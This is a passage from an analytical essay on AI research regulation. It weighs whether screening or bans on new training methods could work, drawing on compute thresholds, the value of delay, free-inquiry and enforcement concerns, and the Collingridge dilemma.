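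What happens to a flagged project matters more than the 0.4%. If a flag leads to a day of closer reading, 2,006 flags would keep about ten people busy for a year. If it leads to a ban, the regulator stops about 250 ordinary projects for each consequential one. That is worthwhile only if letting a consequential project proceed would do more than 250 times as much harm as stopping an average ordinary one. People will disagree about whether it would, because some expect such a project to bring a real risk of human extinction and others expect a better chatbot. Better forecasting would reduce the number of ordinary projects banned but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

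### From past misses to failed screening

The cases in which people overlooked an important idea seem to support a simple argument against advance screening:

1. Experts failed to recognize several highly consequential ideas in advance.
2. They will find the next ones just as hard to recognize.
3. A restriction works only if somebody identifies the consequential projects beforehand.
4. Letting a few of those projects through defeats the restriction.

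Therefore, advance screening fails.

The record supports the claim that capability significance was hard to recognize in the past, though nobody had asked those experts to forecast capabilities. It is less certain that recognizing it will be as hard in the future. The attention mechanism could not show its full value until several other inventions existed, while a new idea today can be tried immediately with strong base models and mature software. But language models still predict exceptional results poorly, and small tests can still miss gains that depend on scale.

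A restriction can stop an important technique without singling it out, so the weakest premise is that it has to identify which technique will matter. A ban on all new training methods would have stopped GRPO even if nobody had seen anything special in it. The whitelist also blocks new techniques by default, but it only postpones the judgment, because somebody eventually has to decide whether to approve each one. By 2020 people had used the transformer for translation without harm for three years, and inspectors might well have approved it before GPT-3.

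A restriction can still work when an idea gets through, if regulators can block the idea's use at large scale. Scher considers a cluster of 8 H100s effectively undetectable, but notes that researchers need far more chips to show that a method works at scale, and are then easier to find. How much this helps depends on the limit. The draft would have allowed GPT-3 with approval, because GPT-3 used less than a third of the proposed maximum.

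Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to block this way because it starts from an existing model. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, generating and training on them took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, well below the draft's separate limit of 10²³ for further training of older models. Inspectors could have stopped that run only by keeping GRPO off the whitelist.

Supporters of screening can also argue that delay is valuable even if somebody else would soon have the same idea. Stopping a single project would often delay an idea only briefly, since several groups may be close to it, as with attention, and competitors often copy a demonstrated success within a year. A rule that applies to everyone could cause a longer delay. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure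 speculative. A year's worth of progress would then take 10 to 100 years if progress were proportional to effort, or about 3 to 10 years if it were proportional to the square root of effort.

Delay isn't always safer, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its supply of compute keeps growing. The laboratory remains exposed to the risks of its current model during the pause, then catches up quickly and spends less time at each later level of capability. In a version where research during the pause teaches nothing about safety, pausing before month 12.8 lowers total risk and pausing later raises it. The result for early pauses assumes that the risk from advancing rises no more than in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, even an early pause could increase total risk. The case for delay is strongest if people use the time to make AI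 safer and chips don't accumulate in the meantime.

### Lost benefits, free inquiry and enforcement

Critics can point out that a broad ban works because it stops harmless projects too. The techniques that made language models more capable also improved translation, speech recognition and image analysis. Article VIII permits research on applications, but general methods can come out of narrow applications, as the attention mechanism did, so a regulator who wants to catch the next such method can't fully honor that exemption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that its agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry, but argues that racing toward superintelligence is worse.

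The objection from free inquiry concerns both the research such rules prevent and the power they create. The draft would forbid people to teach or publish prohibited research, and the list of such research could change within a day. It would also let officials interview researchers and track where they work. Scher warns that governments could misuse some verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The drafters reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power far more.

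In the United States, such rules would also face constitutional challenges. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In 1996 a federal court in California held that the source code of an encryption program is speech protected by the First Amendment. By then strong encryption software had already spread over the internet, even though the government had classified encryption as a munition for decades.

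Nuclear secrecy had a physical bottleneck, since building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. AI research needs chips, but often so few that inspectors can't find them. The drafters hope to compensate by monitoring people. They estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the relevant population in the thousands or tens of thousands. Monitoring that many people may be manageable while humans do most of the research. Scher and Barnett warn that restrictions on human researchers would become much less effective if AI systems could do the work themselves.

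A rule can have a large effect even if it is imperfectly enforced, because most researchers and investors want to work legally. But if law-abiding laboratories obeyed it and secret state programs ignored it, progress would slow and people who accept no oversight would do a larger share of the remaining work.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time its effects are clear, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

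Attention fits this description well. Restricting it in September 2014 would have affected a handful of small projects, but nobody could have given a good reason to do so. By 2023 many people could, but the method was already in public code, textbooks and products used by hundreds of millions of people.

In a 2026 paper, Barnett responds to the dilemma by favoring early action. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but considers some other setbacks recoverable, such as countries refusing international inspections. Since nobody can tell when the last good opportunity to act will pass, Barnett recommends preparing early so that governments could restrain AI later if they chose to. Critics can use the same uncertainty to argue against bans, because regulators are most likely to ban the wrong things early on.

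Collingridge himself advised relying less on forecasting and more on keeping technologies easy to correct. This favors monitoring chips and large training runs over judging research proposals, since governments can relax such controls if they prove unnecessary and tighten them if a danger appears. They can't withdraw an idea once it is public. A ban on research is easier to undo than publication, because somebody can run the experiment later, but people who needed its benefits in the meantime will have gone without them.
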